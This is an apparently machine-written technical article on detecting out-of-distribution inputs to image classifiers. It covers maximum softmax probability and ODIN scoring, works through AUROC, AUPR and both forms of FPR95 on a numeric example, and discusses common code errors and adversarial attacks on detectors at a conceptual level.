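# Detecting out-of-distribution inputs to neural networks: confidence scores, outlier exposure, the metrics AUROC, AUPR and FPR95, and their collapse under adversarial perturbation

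## What an out-of-distribution detector is asked to do

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising, while a trained machine-learning model is in use, inputs that differ in kind from its training data. A classifier that sorts photographs of animals will eventually receive a photograph of a car, and it has no way to decline to answer. An OOD detector is an extra component that should flag the car. People want such detectors mostly in settings where a wrong answer has serious consequences. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a driving system that should warn the driver and hand over control when it meets a scene unlike anything in its training.

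### Why a classifier always answers

The classifiers in question are neural networks with a fixed list of K classes. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs and the running example here, has ten: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. For each image the network computes one raw number per class. These numbers are the logits, z₁ to z_K, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities:

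p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K))

The prediction is the class with the largest p_k. Every p_k is positive and they sum to one, whatever the image. A CIFAR-10 classifier has no eleventh output for "none of these", so any probability that does not go to "cat" must go to the other nine classes. Softmax also depends only on the differences between logits. In a three-class network, logits of 12, 10 and 9 give probabilities of about 84%, 11% and 4%, and logits of 2, 0 and −1 give exactly the same probabilities. If the overall size of the logits indicated that the image resembled none of the classes, softmax would discard that information.

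A classifier with ten classes seldom responds to a strange image by giving each class a probability of roughly 10%. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, point to the exponential in the softmax formula, which turns small differences between logits into large differences between probabilities. When they fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, it gave its predicted digit an average probability of 91%.

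A network trained only on cats and dogs learns whatever features distinguish them, so it can confidently label an airplane that happens to have some of those features. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, use this example to separate uncertainty about which known label is right from uncertainty about whether the input belongs to the training distribution at all. A blurred animal that could be a cat or a dog has an uncertain label but still belongs to that distribution, unlike the airplane. They conclude that using such classifiers to detect outliers is a fundamentally mistaken approach, though they grant that it sometimes gives reasonable results on benchmarks.

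### What counts as out-of-distribution

Most training relies on the assumption that future inputs will come from the same distribution as the training data. Inputs that do are in-distribution (ID), and inputs from any other distribution are out-of-distribution (OOD). This definition is too broad to be very useful, because even a new camera or a change of season alters the distribution. Researchers therefore distinguish semantic shift, in which inputs belong to classes the classifier does not know, from covariate shift, in which the images look different but their correct labels stay the same. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, give the example of a vision model trained on daytime images that then has to work at night.

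Most benchmarks treat an input as OOD only if its content changes. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a widely used benchmark, counts a blurry picture of a dog as ID because "dog" is still the right answer and the classifier should find it. The paper also formally defines a distribution as OOD relative to a reference distribution if there are regions that contain an arbitrarily large share of its probability and practically none of the reference distribution's. These regions cover inputs and labels jointly, so a picture of a car labelled "car" is OOD for an animal dataset because it has zero probability there.

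Some users have reason to depart from this convention. Yang and colleagues also describe OOD inputs as those to which a model "cannot or does not want to generalize". On that reading, a medical classifier may rightly reject any input that departs from its training conditions, including an image from an unfamiliar scanner. Safety engineers start from the operational design domain, the conditions under which a system's makers argue that it is safe. In an example from Hodge and colleagues, a Chinese traffic sign lies outside the domain of a car built for Europe. A rare European sign with only a handful of training images lies inside the domain, but the model may never have learned it. A good detector would flag both signs, but a benchmark based on class labels would treat only the Chinese one as an outlier.

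Outliers also differ in how much they resemble the training data. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, CIFAR-100 is near-OOD because it consists of similar small photographs of objects, such as bottles and apples, from a hundred other classes. SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, is far-OOD. *COOkeD* (2025) says that near-OOD data change only the content, while far-OOD data also change the appearance, which makes them easier to tell apart from the training data. Zhang and colleagues removed 1,203 images from one of their near-OOD sets and 1,305 from one of their far-OOD sets because the content overlapped with CIFAR's. ImageNet's thousand varied classes make resemblance hard to define, so for ImageNet they sorted the outlier datasets by how poorly existing detectors did on them, and counted the harder ones as near-OOD.

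### A score and a threshold

A detector consists of a function S, which gives each input x an anomaly score that is higher for more anomalous inputs, and a threshold λ. If S(x) is at least λ, the detector flags the input. Otherwise it accepts the input and the classifier's label stands. The simplest score is one minus the maximum softmax probability (MSP), which is the probability the classifier gives its predicted class. An image that the classifier labels a ship with 97% probability scores 0.03, and one that it labels a ship with 45% probability scores 0.55. With λ at 0.4, the detector accepts the first image and flags the second. Such detectors are post-hoc, meaning they work on an existing classifier without retraining it.

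Each input then leads to one of four outcomes:

| Outcome | In a hospital | In a car |
|---|---|---|
| Caught outlier (OOD, flagged) | A doctor reads the scan | The car slows down or hands over control |
| Missed outlier (OOD, accepted) | The patient gets a diagnosis from a list that lacks the real disease | The car acts on a false label for an unknown object |
| False alarm (ID, flagged) | A doctor spends time on a scan that the model could have handled | The car disregards a real sign, or disturbs the driver for nothing |
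| Accepted normal input (ID, accepted) | The model's diagnosis goes through | The car acts on the label |

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Confidence Estimation*, combine the two kinds of error into a single risk. If π is the share of inputs that are ID, the risk is π times the probability of flagging an ID input, plus (1 − π) times the probability of accepting an OOD input. This formula treats both errors as equally bad, but few hospitals would. When outliers are rare, a detector that never flags anything can also have a lower risk than one that catches most of them. If 100 of 10,000 scans are OOD, a detector that catches 95% of these and flags 5% of the normal scans misses 5 outliers and raises 495 false alarms, for a total of 500 errors. A detector that never flags anything makes only 100. The score doesn't determine how many unnecessary readings are acceptable to avoid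 missing one outlier, so whoever sets the threshold λ has to decide.

### Neighbouring tasks

An input that the detector correctly accepts as ID can still receive the wrong label. Misclassification detection, also called failure prediction, looks for these errors. For example, a CIFAR-10 dog labeled "cat" is ID, but someone relying on the label would still want a warning. Zhu and colleagues found that many popular OOD detection methods make misclassifications harder to detect. They attribute this to the methods also lowering confidence on correctly classified ID inputs, which makes those inputs harder to separate from misclassified ones. In medical imaging, *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (2022) likewise reports that better OOD detection does not necessarily improve the detection of errors on ID inputs.

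One response is to use two scores, each with its own threshold. In *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, Li, Sha and colleagues (2026) first check whether the input is ID, then whether the label can be trusted, and accept a prediction only if it passes both checks. Their approach is meant for systems such as fire detectors, where a missed fire is dangerous and repeated alarms over steam or fog reduce users' trust. They also show that the two aims can conflict. Training a network on CIFAR-100 with CutMix, which pastes pieces of one image into another, improved its detection of handwritten digits as outliers but made its confidence less useful for spotting its own mistakes.

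Open-set recognition is much closer to OOD detection. Both ask a classifier to label known classes and reject unknown ones, and they differ mainly in how researchers build the test. In open-set work, the unknown classes are usually held out from the same or a similar dataset. One such test trains on four CIFAR-10 classes and uses ten CIFAR-100 classes as the unknowns. OOD benchmarks treat a whole dataset as ID and use other datasets as outliers. In *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, Wang, Vaze and Han (2024) ran methods from both fields on both kinds of test and found that methods that did well on one tended to do well on the other. However, open-set researchers discourage the use of extra training data, and so exclude outlier exposure, the practice of training on example outliers.

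Detecting adversarial examples is a separate task from OOD detection. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually very slightly, to make a model err. If the alteration makes a classifier read a stop sign as a speed limit, the image still shows a stop sign. Chen, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks*, argue that such inputs should count as ID as long as the change is small. By that standard, an OOD detector is right to accept the altered stop sign, even though a car relying on the classifier may fail to stop.

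### Perturbations and the two attack goals

The alteration, δ, is called an adversarial perturbation. The perturbation budget ε usually limits how much any single pixel value can change, written ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε. Digital images often store each value in 8 bits, as a whole number from 0 to 255, so the smallest step is 1/255 of the range, as Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) note in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. A budget of 8/255 lets an attacker change every value by up to eight steps, so a value of 120 can become anything from 112 to 128. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, use this budget for CIFAR-10 and half of it for ImageNet, on the principle that no permitted change should alter the true label. An adversarial perturbation need not be invisible, as *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) points out.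 *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) calls 8/255 unrealistically strong because even simple algorithms can detect the altered images almost perfectly.

An attacker can target the detector instead of the classifier. One attack makes an OOD input look normal by finding a δ within the budget that brings S(x + δ) below λ, so the detector misses an outlier it would have caught. In an example from Chen and colleagues, the detector accepts an altered image of a mailbox, the classifier labels it a stop sign, and the car acts on that label. The other attack makes a normal input look anomalous by raising its score to λ or above, which causes a false alarm. For example, the detector rejects a real stop sign and the car fails to stop. Neither attack changes what the image shows, so the correct verdict stays the same.

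Research began with the first goal, in work such as *Better the Devil you Know* (2019), and Chen and colleagues believed they were the first to consider the second. An attacker may also pursue both at once. According to Lyons Keenan, Erfani and Leckie (2025), in *HALO*, this is strictly harder to withstand because the scores of the two groups can move towards each other from both sides, which in effect doubles the attacker's budget. Their example of an OOD input is fog over a road, which should make a self-driving car slow down but may not if an attacker disguises it. Most benchmarks would treat fog over a familiar road as ID because only the appearance has changed, so even specialists do not always follow that convention.

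### How the task got its present form

In 2016, Hendrycks and Gimpel set the pattern for later work by posing misclassification detection and OOD detection as two related problems and proposing the MSP as a baseline for both. Testing OOD detection required outliers, and since nobody can sample every kind of input a classifier wasn't trained on, they reused existing datasets. They tested a CIFAR-10 classifier on photographs from SUN, which covers 397 kinds of scene, and a handwritten-digit classifier on handwritten characters from Omniglot and printed ones from notMNIST. Outside vision, they tested a film-review classifier on product reviews and a speech recogniser on noisy recordings. The words in the recordings were unchanged and only the sound differed, so these first OOD tests included covariate shift, which most later image benchmarks left out.

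The method takes little effort and anyone can repeat it, which probably explains much of its success. Its weakness is that two datasets rarely differ only in their classes. Wang and colleagues observe that when researchers test an ImageNet model on scenes from the Places dataset, content and appearance change together. A high score on such a test may therefore reflect the style of the photographs as much as the unfamiliar things in them.

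Hendrycks and Gimpel rejected accuracy as a measure because, as the hospital example shows, a detector that never flags anything has high accuracy when outliers are rare. They proposed AUROC, the probability that a random OOD input scores as more anomalous than a random ID input, and AUPR, the area under the precision-recall curve, which takes account of how common each group is. Both cover all thresholds, so researchers can compare detectors before choosing λ.

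## Computing AUROC, AUPR and FPR95

All three metrics are computed from the anomaly score of each input in a test set and a label marking that input as ID or OOD. For example, a detector might give each of 100 OOD inputs and 1,000 ID inputs a whole-number score from 1 to 5, where 5 is the most anomalous. Real detectors usually produce much finer scores, but the arithmetic is the same.

### Rates at one threshold

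With OOD as the positive class, the caught outliers at a threshold λ are the true positives (TP), the missed outliers are the false negatives (FN), the false alarms are the false positives (FP) and the accepted normal inputs are the true negatives (TN). Two rates describe how the detector treats each group:

true positive rate (TPR) = TP / (TP + FN)

false positive rate (FPR) = FP / (FP + TN)

The TPR is the share of OOD inputs that the detector flags, and the FPR is the share of ID inputs that it flags. Recall is another name for the TPR. Precision is the share of flagged inputs that really are OOD:

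precision = TP / (TP + FP)

The table shows the number of inputs of each kind at each level, and the rates that result from flagging all inputs at or above that level.

| Level | OOD inputs | ID inputs | TPR (recall) | FPR | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 60 | 10 | 60% | 1% | 85.7% |
| 4 | 25 | 40 | 85% | 5% | 63.0% |
| 3 | 10 | 150 | 95% | 20% | 32.2% |
| 2 | 4 | 300 | 99% | 50% | 16.5% |
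| 1 | 1 | 500 | 100% | 100% | 9.1% |

With λ at 3, for example, the detector flags 60 + 25 + 10 = 95 of the 100 outliers and 10 + 40 + 150 = 200 of the 1,000 normal inputs, so its TPR is 95% and its FPR is 20%. About two thirds of its alarms are still false, because there are ten normal inputs for every outlier. The TPR is computed from the outliers alone and the FPR from the normal inputs alone, so neither changes if the researcher adds more inputs of either kind with the same spread of scores. Precision depends on both groups, so it changes when the ratio between them does.

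### AUROC as a count of correctly ranked pairs

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the TPR against the FPR as the threshold falls. In the example it starts at the origin, where the detector flags nothing, and passes through (1%, 60%), (5%, 85%), (20%, 95%) and (50%, 99%) before it ends at (100%, 100%). AUROC is the area under this curve. If straight lines join the points, the five strips under them have areas of 0.003, 0.029, 0.135, 0.291 and 0.4975, which add up to 0.9555, or 95.55%.

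The area also equals the probability that a random OOD input scores as more anomalous than a random ID input. Cai, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection on Graphs*, a survey of detectors for data in the form of networks, write AUROC as

AUROC = P(S⁺ > S⁻) + ½ P(S⁺ = S⁻)

where S⁺ is the score of the OOD input and S⁻ that of the ID input. The example has 100 × 1,000 = 100,000 such pairs. Each of the 60 outliers at level 5 scores above 990 ID inputs and ties with 10, which earns it 995 points. The outliers at level 4 earn 970 points each, those at level 3 earn 875, those at level 2 earn 650, and the single one at level 1 earns 250 from its ties alone. The total is 95,550 points out of 100,000, which is 95.55% again. The half point for a tie corresponds to the straight line across a strip of the ROC curve.

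AUROC depends only on how the scores rank the inputs, so a detector that uses 1 − MSP has the same AUROC as one that uses −MSP. Swapping the positive and negative classes also leaves AUROC unchanged, provided that the scores are negated too. Hendrycks and Gimpel prove this by noting that P(S > E) = P(−E > −S), where S is a normal input's confidence and E is an abnormal one's.

### AUPR and average precision

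The precision-recall curve plots precision against recall as the threshold falls, and AUPR is the area underneath it. The usual estimate of this area is average precision (AP):

AP = Σⱼ (Rⱼ − Rⱼ₋₁) Pⱼ, with R₀ = 0

Here Rⱼ and Pⱼ are the recall and precision after the detector has flagged every input down to the j-th highest distinct score. Each outlier thus contributes the precision at the threshold that first catches it, and AP is the average of these contributions. In the example, AUPR-Out, which takes OOD as the positive class, is

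0.60 × 85.7% + 0.25 × 63.0% + 0.10 × 32.2% + 0.04 × 16.5% + 0.01 × 9.1% = 71.1%

For AUPR-In, ID is the positive class and the count starts from the least anomalous level. Level 1 holds 500 ID inputs and one outlier, so precision starts at 99.8%. It falls only to 90.9% once all inputs are counted. AUPR-In is 99.2%, compared with 71.1% for the same detector and scores when outliers are the positive class.

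Most of this gap comes from the mixture of inputs in the test. With π again as the share of inputs that are ID,

precision = (1 − π) TPR / ((1 − π) TPR + π FPR)

At λ = 3, the example's precision is 32.2%. It would be 82.6% with equal numbers of ID and OOD inputs, and 4.5% with one OOD input per hundred ID inputs. AUPR averages such precisions, so it also depends on the ratio of OOD to ID inputs. The next table changes only this ratio and keeps every TPR and FPR fixed.

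| OOD inputs per ID input | AUPR-Out | Chance level | AUPR-In | Chance level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 94.0% | 50% | 93.6% | 50% |
| 1 to 5 | 80.9% | 16.7% | 98.5% | 83.3% |
| 1 to 10 | 71.1% | 9.1% | 99.2% | 90.9% |
| 1 to 100 | 26.7% | 1.0% | 99.9% | 99.0% |

AUROC stays at 95.55% in every row, and FPR95 is also constant. An AUPR is therefore almost impossible to interpret without its base rate, the share of the positive class in the test. For this reason, Hendrycks and Gimpel print the chance level beside each result. Two of their tests have the same AUROC of 95% but very different AUPR-Out. When the CIFAR-10 classifier is tested on scenes, outliers make up 67% of the test and AUPR-Out is 97%. When the film-review classifier is tested on product reviews, outliers make up 11% and AUPR-Out is 60%.

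*Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2018) uses one OOD input for every five ID inputs in all its tests, so the chance level for AUPR is 16.7%. Its unmodified CIFAR-10 classifier, with MSP as the confidence score, has an AUPR of 59.2%. That is well above chance, but it would not be much better than chance in a test with equal numbers of OOD and ID inputs, where the chance level is 50%. *ProtoGCD* (2025) uses equal numbers and treats ID as the positive class, so its AUPR values are not comparable with those in the 2018 paper.

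Some benchmarks contain far more outliers than normal inputs. *OpenMIBOOD* (Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues, 2025) introduces three medical benchmarks in which the average outlier dataset is 3, 24 and 59 times the size of the ID test set. In the third, which uses video frames from gallbladder surgery, a detector that assigns scores at random would have an AUPR-Out of about 98% on an outlier dataset of average size. Gutbrod and colleagues point out that hospitals instead see mostly familiar inputs and few strange ones. They report the harmonic mean of AUPR-In and AUPR-Out, which is low if either value is low. This measure still depends on the mixture, because the harmonic mean of the two chance levels is 2π(1 − π), which is 50% for equal numbers but only about 3% for that surgical dataset. Cai and colleagues instead report average precision for each share of OOD inputs that they test.

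### The two forms of FPR95

FPR95 is the false positive rate at a threshold where the true positive rate is 95%. Its value depends on which class is treated as positive, and papers use both conventions.

In the OOD-positive form, the threshold is low enough to catch 95% of OOD inputs, and FPR95 is the share of ID inputs that the detector flags at that threshold. In the example, that threshold is λ = 3, where the detector flags 200 of the 1,000 ID inputs, so FPR95 is 20%. In the ID-positive form, the threshold is high enough to accept 95% of ID inputs, and FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts. In the example, the detector accepts levels 1 to 3, which hold exactly 950 of the ID inputs and 15 of the OOD inputs, so FPR95 is 15%.

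For a hospital, the first form gives the share of ordinary scans that a doctor must reread to catch 95% of the strange ones. The second gives the share of strange scans that are missed if the doctor rereads 5% of the ordinary ones. Both measures are reasonable, but they can differ widely. *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* (Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund, 2023) simulates the scores of several detectors with identical AUROCs of 84.68%. One has an FPR95 of 46.3% in the OOD-positive form and 80.1% in the ID-positive form. Another has 60.8% and 46.5%, so the choice of form determines which of the two ranks higher.

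Papers do not always make clear which form they use. *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects* (2023) lists studies that use each form and notes that they cite one another but switch between the two without explanation. Hendrycks and colleagues explicitly define the OOD-positive form, as the probability that an ID example raises a false alarm when the detector catches a given percentage of anomalies. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for systems that learn by trial and error, does the same. *In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023), *ProtoGCD* and *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) use the ID-positive form.

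The class that a paper treats as positive for AUROC and AUPR may not be the one it treats as positive for FPR95. Cai and colleagues take OOD as positive for AUROC and AUPR, but define FPR95 as the share of OOD inputs accepted when the threshold is the 95th percentile of ID scores. They state this explicitly and note that other studies fix OOD recall instead. The survey *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) also counts OOD inputs that the detector mistakes for ID, but it describes the result as a measure of false alarms, when such errors would usually be called missed outliers.

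The FPR95 values in *OpenMIBOOD*, by Gutbrod and colleagues, are almost certainly shares of ID images, as in the OOD-positive form. The paper states that OOD is the positive class, but it describes FPR95 as the rate when 95% of the ID data is correctly classified, which suggests the ID-positive form. On its benchmark of cell images, the best detector has FPR95 values of 3.59%, 0.80%, 1.99% and 84.06% on four of the outlier datasets, and exactly 1.20% on four others. These are 9, 2, 5, 211 and 3 divided by 251, the number of ID test images in the benchmark. The outlier datasets have different sizes, mostly in the thousands, so shares of OOD images would not all be multiples of 1/251.

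*GOLD* (Wang, Qiu and colleagues, 2025), which proposes a detector for graphs, describes FPR95 in two conflicting ways, with no such clue to show which one it reports. One paragraph of its appendix first describes the metric as the false positive rate of OOD examples when the true positive rate of ID examples is 95%, then a few sentences later as the probability of misclassifying ID samples as OOD. The paper's largest improvement is on a network of video-game streamers, where FPR95 falls from 33.57% to 1.78%. That 1.78% is the share of outliers the new detector misses under the first description, but the share of normal inputs it wrongly flags under the second.

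AUROC and AUPR are threshold-independent but FPR95 is not, although people often describe all three that way. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues class FPR95 as a fixed-threshold metric, and Hendrycks and colleagues say that it measures performance at "one strict threshold". The confusion probably arises because the 95% requirement determines λ from the test scores, so nobody has to choose it by hand. In the OOD-positive form, λ depends on the outliers, so a CIFAR-10 detector may have one threshold when tested on SVHN and another when tested on CIFAR-100. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues point out that a detector in use has to work with a single threshold for all inputs. In the ID-positive form, λ depends only on the ID scores and stays the same for every outlier dataset. Neither form measures the detector's performance at other thresholds. In the example, moving λ from 3 to 4 cuts false alarms from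 20% to 5%, but it also reduces the share of outliers caught from 95% to 85%.

Some papers also report the true negative rate at 95% TPR, which is 100% minus FPR95 and so has the same two forms. Some report detection error, the lowest achievable error rate if ID and OOD inputs are equally common. In the example this is 10%, at λ = 4, where the detector misses 15% of outliers and flags 5% of normal inputs. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues note that other papers compute detection error at a fixed TPR of 95%, which here would give 12.5%.

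### Chance levels

A detector that assigns scores at random flags about the same share of in-distribution and out-of-distribution inputs at any threshold. Its ROC curve is therefore close to the diagonal, and its AUROC is about 50%. Its precision is about equal to the base rate of the positive class, so its AUPR is too. Its FPR95 is about 95%, because a threshold that catches 95% of the positives also flags about 95% of the negatives.

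| Metric | Example | Chance level | Better when |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 95.55% | 50% | Higher |
| AUPR-Out | 71.1% | Share of OOD inputs (here 9.1%) | Higher |
| AUPR-In | 99.2% | Share of ID inputs (here 90.9%) | Higher |
| FPR95, OOD-positive form | 20% | 95% | Lower |
| FPR95, ID-positive form | 15% | 95% | Lower |

An FPR95 of 90% is slightly better than guessing, which gives 95%, although it can look like complete failure. Cai and colleagues tested eight detectors on artificial networks. When they altered only the features or the links of the outliers, average AUROCs lay between 48.9% and 51.5%, and the detectors accepted roughly 94% to 96% of OOD inputs, as guessing would. When they introduced unknown classes, one detector reached an AUROC of 61.1% but still accepted 91.6% of the outliers.

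A detector that gives every input the same score also has an AUROC of 50%, because every pair is a tie. But its FPR95 is 100%, because any threshold that flags 95% of the outliers flags every other input too.

### Errors in the code

Computing these metrics with a software library takes a few lines of code, but small differences in those lines can change the result by more than the improvement a paper reports.

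Errors often come from the sign of the score. Passing the MSP unchanged to a function that expects anomaly scores changes the example's AUROC from 95.55% to 4.45%. That is easy to notice, but an error that affects only one metric is easier to miss. Switching AUPR from one positive class to the other requires new labels and negated scores. The Python OOD detection library pytorch-ood changes both in *Source code for pytorch_ood.utils.metrics*. An evaluation routine in another library, detectors, appears to change only the labels, so it computes AUPR-Out from scores that are high for ID inputs. In the five-level example, the same mistake would give a correct AUROC of 95.55% but an AUPR-Out of 6.6%, below the chance level of 9.1%, which is a sign of an error in the code.

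An AUROC far below 50% can also be genuine. In one *OpenMIBOOD* test, a classifier of surgical instruments often labels robotic instruments, which were absent from its training data, as graspers. Its average confidence in that label is 94.04% on these outliers and 79.07% on normal images. Detectors based on the classifier's outputs have an average AUROC of 33.71% on this dataset. When Wang, Qiu and colleagues removed three terms from the training of their detector, its AUROC fell to 1.21% on a network of Amazon products in which the outliers had altered features. Reversing the sign of the score would have raised this to 98.79%. But the same training recipe gave 96.67% when the outliers had altered links instead, and reversing the sign there would have lowered the AUROC to 3.33%. Choosing the right sign for each test would have required knowing which inputs were outliers.

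Tied scores cause errors that are harder to notice. Ties are common even in detectors with fine-grained scores, because a very confident classifier can give many images a probability that the computer rounds to exactly 1. If a program sorts the inputs and goes through them one at a time without grouping equal scores, its result depends on the order in which the inputs arrived. In the example, AUROC is 97.95% if the outliers come first within each score level and 93.15% if they come last. *metric_utils.py*, a script from a research project, avoids this by evaluating the rates only where the score changes.

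Ties also make it matter whether a detector flags scores above the threshold or at or above it. The 95th percentile of the example's ID scores is 3. A detector that flags only scores above 3 accepts 95% of ID inputs, as intended, and the ID-positive FPR95 is 15%. If the code flags scores at or above 3, it accepts only 80% of ID inputs and 5% of outliers. The reported FPR95 is then 5%, which is lower only because the detector misses the 95% target.

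Some libraries compute AUPR with trapezoids, joining the points of the precision-recall curve with straight lines. This works for the ROC curve, but on the precision-recall curve it can overstate precision. If the detector flags levels 5 and 4 and a random half of level 3, it catches 90 outliers and flags 125 normal inputs, for a precision of 41.9%. The straight line between the two neighbouring points gives 47.6%. The curve also needs a starting point at zero recall, where precision is undefined, and libraries usually set it to 100%. With trapezoids, as in pytorch-ood, the example's AUPR-Out is 80.2% instead of 71.1%.

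The error can also make a detector's score too low. *OOD Detection Metrics*, the documentation of the Python package ood-metrics, includes a test with one outlier and four normal inputs, in which the outlier has the second-highest score. The package prints an AUPR of 0.25, which matches the trapezoid method. Average precision would be 0.5, because a threshold that catches the outlier flags two inputs, and only one is an outlier. *metric_utils.py* uses average precision, so its AUPR values are not strictly comparable with those of pytorch-ood. The gap usually shrinks when a test has many inputs and few ties.

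A small test set may have no threshold at which the TPR is exactly 95%. *OpenMIBOOD* includes a set of abdominal scans with only 18 test images. Correctly identifying 17 of them gives a TPR of 94.4%, and identifying all 18 gives 100%. pytorch-ood uses the first threshold at which the TPR reaches at least 95%, so it would require all 18, and a single difficult scan could determine the result. *metric_utils.py* uses the threshold whose TPR is nearest to 95%, which would require only 17.

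The choice of threshold rule can matter even with 100 outliers. If one outlier in the five-level example moves from level 3 to level 2, the detector catches 94% of outliers at λ = 3 and still catches 99% at λ = 2. AUROC falls only from 95.55% to 95.33%. FPR95 in the OOD-positive form stays at 20% under the nearest-threshold rule but rises to 50% under the rule that requires catching at least 95% of outliers.

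## Scoring inputs with a trained classifier

The metrics in the previous section require an anomaly score for each input. A post-hoc detector can compute this score from a trained network's softmax probabilities, logits, or features. The features are the numbers in the second-to-last layer, and the last layer computes each logit as a weighted sum of them. Features hold information that the later steps discard, but a detector that uses them needs access to the network's internals and usually to its training data.

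### The maximum softmax probability

The oldest of these scores is one minus the maximum softmax probability (MSP), or 1 − max_k p_k(x). In Hendrycks and Gimpel's 2016 experiments, it gave an AUROC of 95% for CIFAR-10 against SUN scenes, but the classifiers were still highly confident on outliers. The CIFAR-10 classifier's average confidence was 72% on the scenes. The handwritten-digit classifier's was 91% on random noise and 92% on the printed characters of notMNIST.

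These confidences can still help separate noise from digits, even though they are wrong as probabilities, since no digit is the right label for noise. The AUROC on the noise was 90%, which means that if we pair a random digit with a random noise image, the noise image has the higher confidence in only about one pair in ten. The digit classifier mislabels only 1.69% of its test images, and a classifier that accurate tends to give a clear digit a probability very close to 100%. If a typical digit gets 99.9% and a typical noise image gets 91%, their anomaly scores are 0.001 and 0.09, and a threshold of 0.05 separates them.

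A low MSP can come from an out-of-distribution image or from an in-distribution image that the classifier mislabelled. The classifier's average confidence was 80% on the CIFAR-10 images it mislabelled, not far above the 72% for scenes.

The same baseline gave uneven results on text. AUROC was 95% with 40 Reuters news subjects as ID and 12 others as outliers, but 75% with 15 newsgroups as ID and five others as outliers. Hendrycks and Gimpel also trained a network on *Wall Street Journal* articles to label each word's part of speech. Its AUROC was 80% on tweets but 61% on weblogs, which are closer in style to a newspaper, and its average confidence on the weblogs was 93%. These results are mostly of historical interest because the text classifiers were tiny by present standards, and some did little more than average a document's word vectors.

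The maximum softmax probability (MSP) is still a common baseline for classifiers trained on CIFAR-10. *Generative Cross-Entropy* (2026) reports that, with standard training, it achieves an AUROC of about 86% with CIFAR-100 as the out-of-distribution data and 88% with SVHN. Across training runs that differed only in random seed, the standard deviation was 0.5 points for CIFAR-100 and 3.2 points for SVHN. In some runs the network happened to label SVHN's house numbers with high confidence. Results from a single trained network are therefore weak evidence of how well a score works, even when the dataset and training recipe are fixed.

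### Temperature and input perturbation in ODIN

Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, added two steps to the MSP and called the result ODIN. The first step divides every logit by a temperature T before the softmax:

p_k(x; T) = exp(z_k / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Ordinary softmax has T = 1. A high temperature pulls all the probabilities towards 1/K and can also reverse which of two images scores higher. The table shows a made-up example with four classes.

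| Image | Logits | MSP at T = 1 | MSP at T = 10 | Total gap to the top logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog (ID) | 8, 6, 0, 0 | 88.0% | 36.8% | 18 |
| Outlier | 6, 2, 2, 2 | 94.8% | 33.2% | 12 |

At T = 1 the outlier looks more normal than the dog, because the dog has one close rival, say the cat class. At T = 10 the order is right, because the other two classes are so far behind. Liang and colleagues found this pattern in a real CIFAR-10 network. The logits for a dog image were high for "dog" and "cat" and much lower for vehicles, while an outlier had one large logit and a cluster of similar ones. For large T, a Taylor expansion gives

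max_k p_k(x; T) ≈ 1 / (K − (1/T) Σ_k (z_max − z_k))

so the ranking depends only on the total gap between the top logit and the others. Once T passes about 100, raising it further makes little difference, and 1,000 was a typical setting.

Liu, Lochman and Zach (2023) remark in *GEN* that monotone transformations of the logits should leave the AUROC of the MSP unchanged. Dividing by T is such a transformation, so the reversal in the table conflicts with this remark. The remark holds with two classes, where the MSP depends only on the gap between the two logits, but not in general. In the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, a much milder temperature, of the kind people use to make probabilities match accuracy, raised the MSP's far-OOD AUROC on ImageNet from 85.2% to 87.6%.

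ODIN's second step changes the image slightly before scoring it:

x̃ = x + ε sign(∇ₓ log max_k p_k(x; T))

The gradient ∇ₓ shows whether each pixel value must rise or fall to increase the confidence, and the method moves every value by ε in that direction. An adversarial attack on a classifier uses the same calculation to lower the confidence in the true label. To a first approximation, the step raises the log-probability by ε times the sum of the gradient's absolute values. If that sum is 100 for one image and 40 for another, an ε of 0.001 raises their log-probabilities by 0.10 and 0.04. Liang and colleagues observed larger gradients on ID images than on most outliers, including outliers with the same confidence, so the step increases the difference between the two groups' scores. The step requires a backward pass and a second forward pass. According to *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty,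 Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), the temperature generally contributes more to the separation than the perturbation does.

A later detector, PRO, instead perturbs the image to reduce the confidence and uses the drop to detect outliers, for which it is larger. *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing* (Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio, 2026) found that the direction of the perturbation affects which attacks each detector can withstand.

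In ODIN's first results, FPR95 in the ID-positive form fell from 34.7% to 4.3% for a DenseNet classifier trained on CIFAR-10, with cropped TinyImageNet pictures as outliers. With a Wide ResNet instead, it fell only from 38.9% to 23.4%. The gain was much smaller when the outliers closely resembled the training data. With 80 of CIFAR-100's classes as ID and the other 20 as outliers, the DenseNet's rate fell only from 84.1% to 81.1%.

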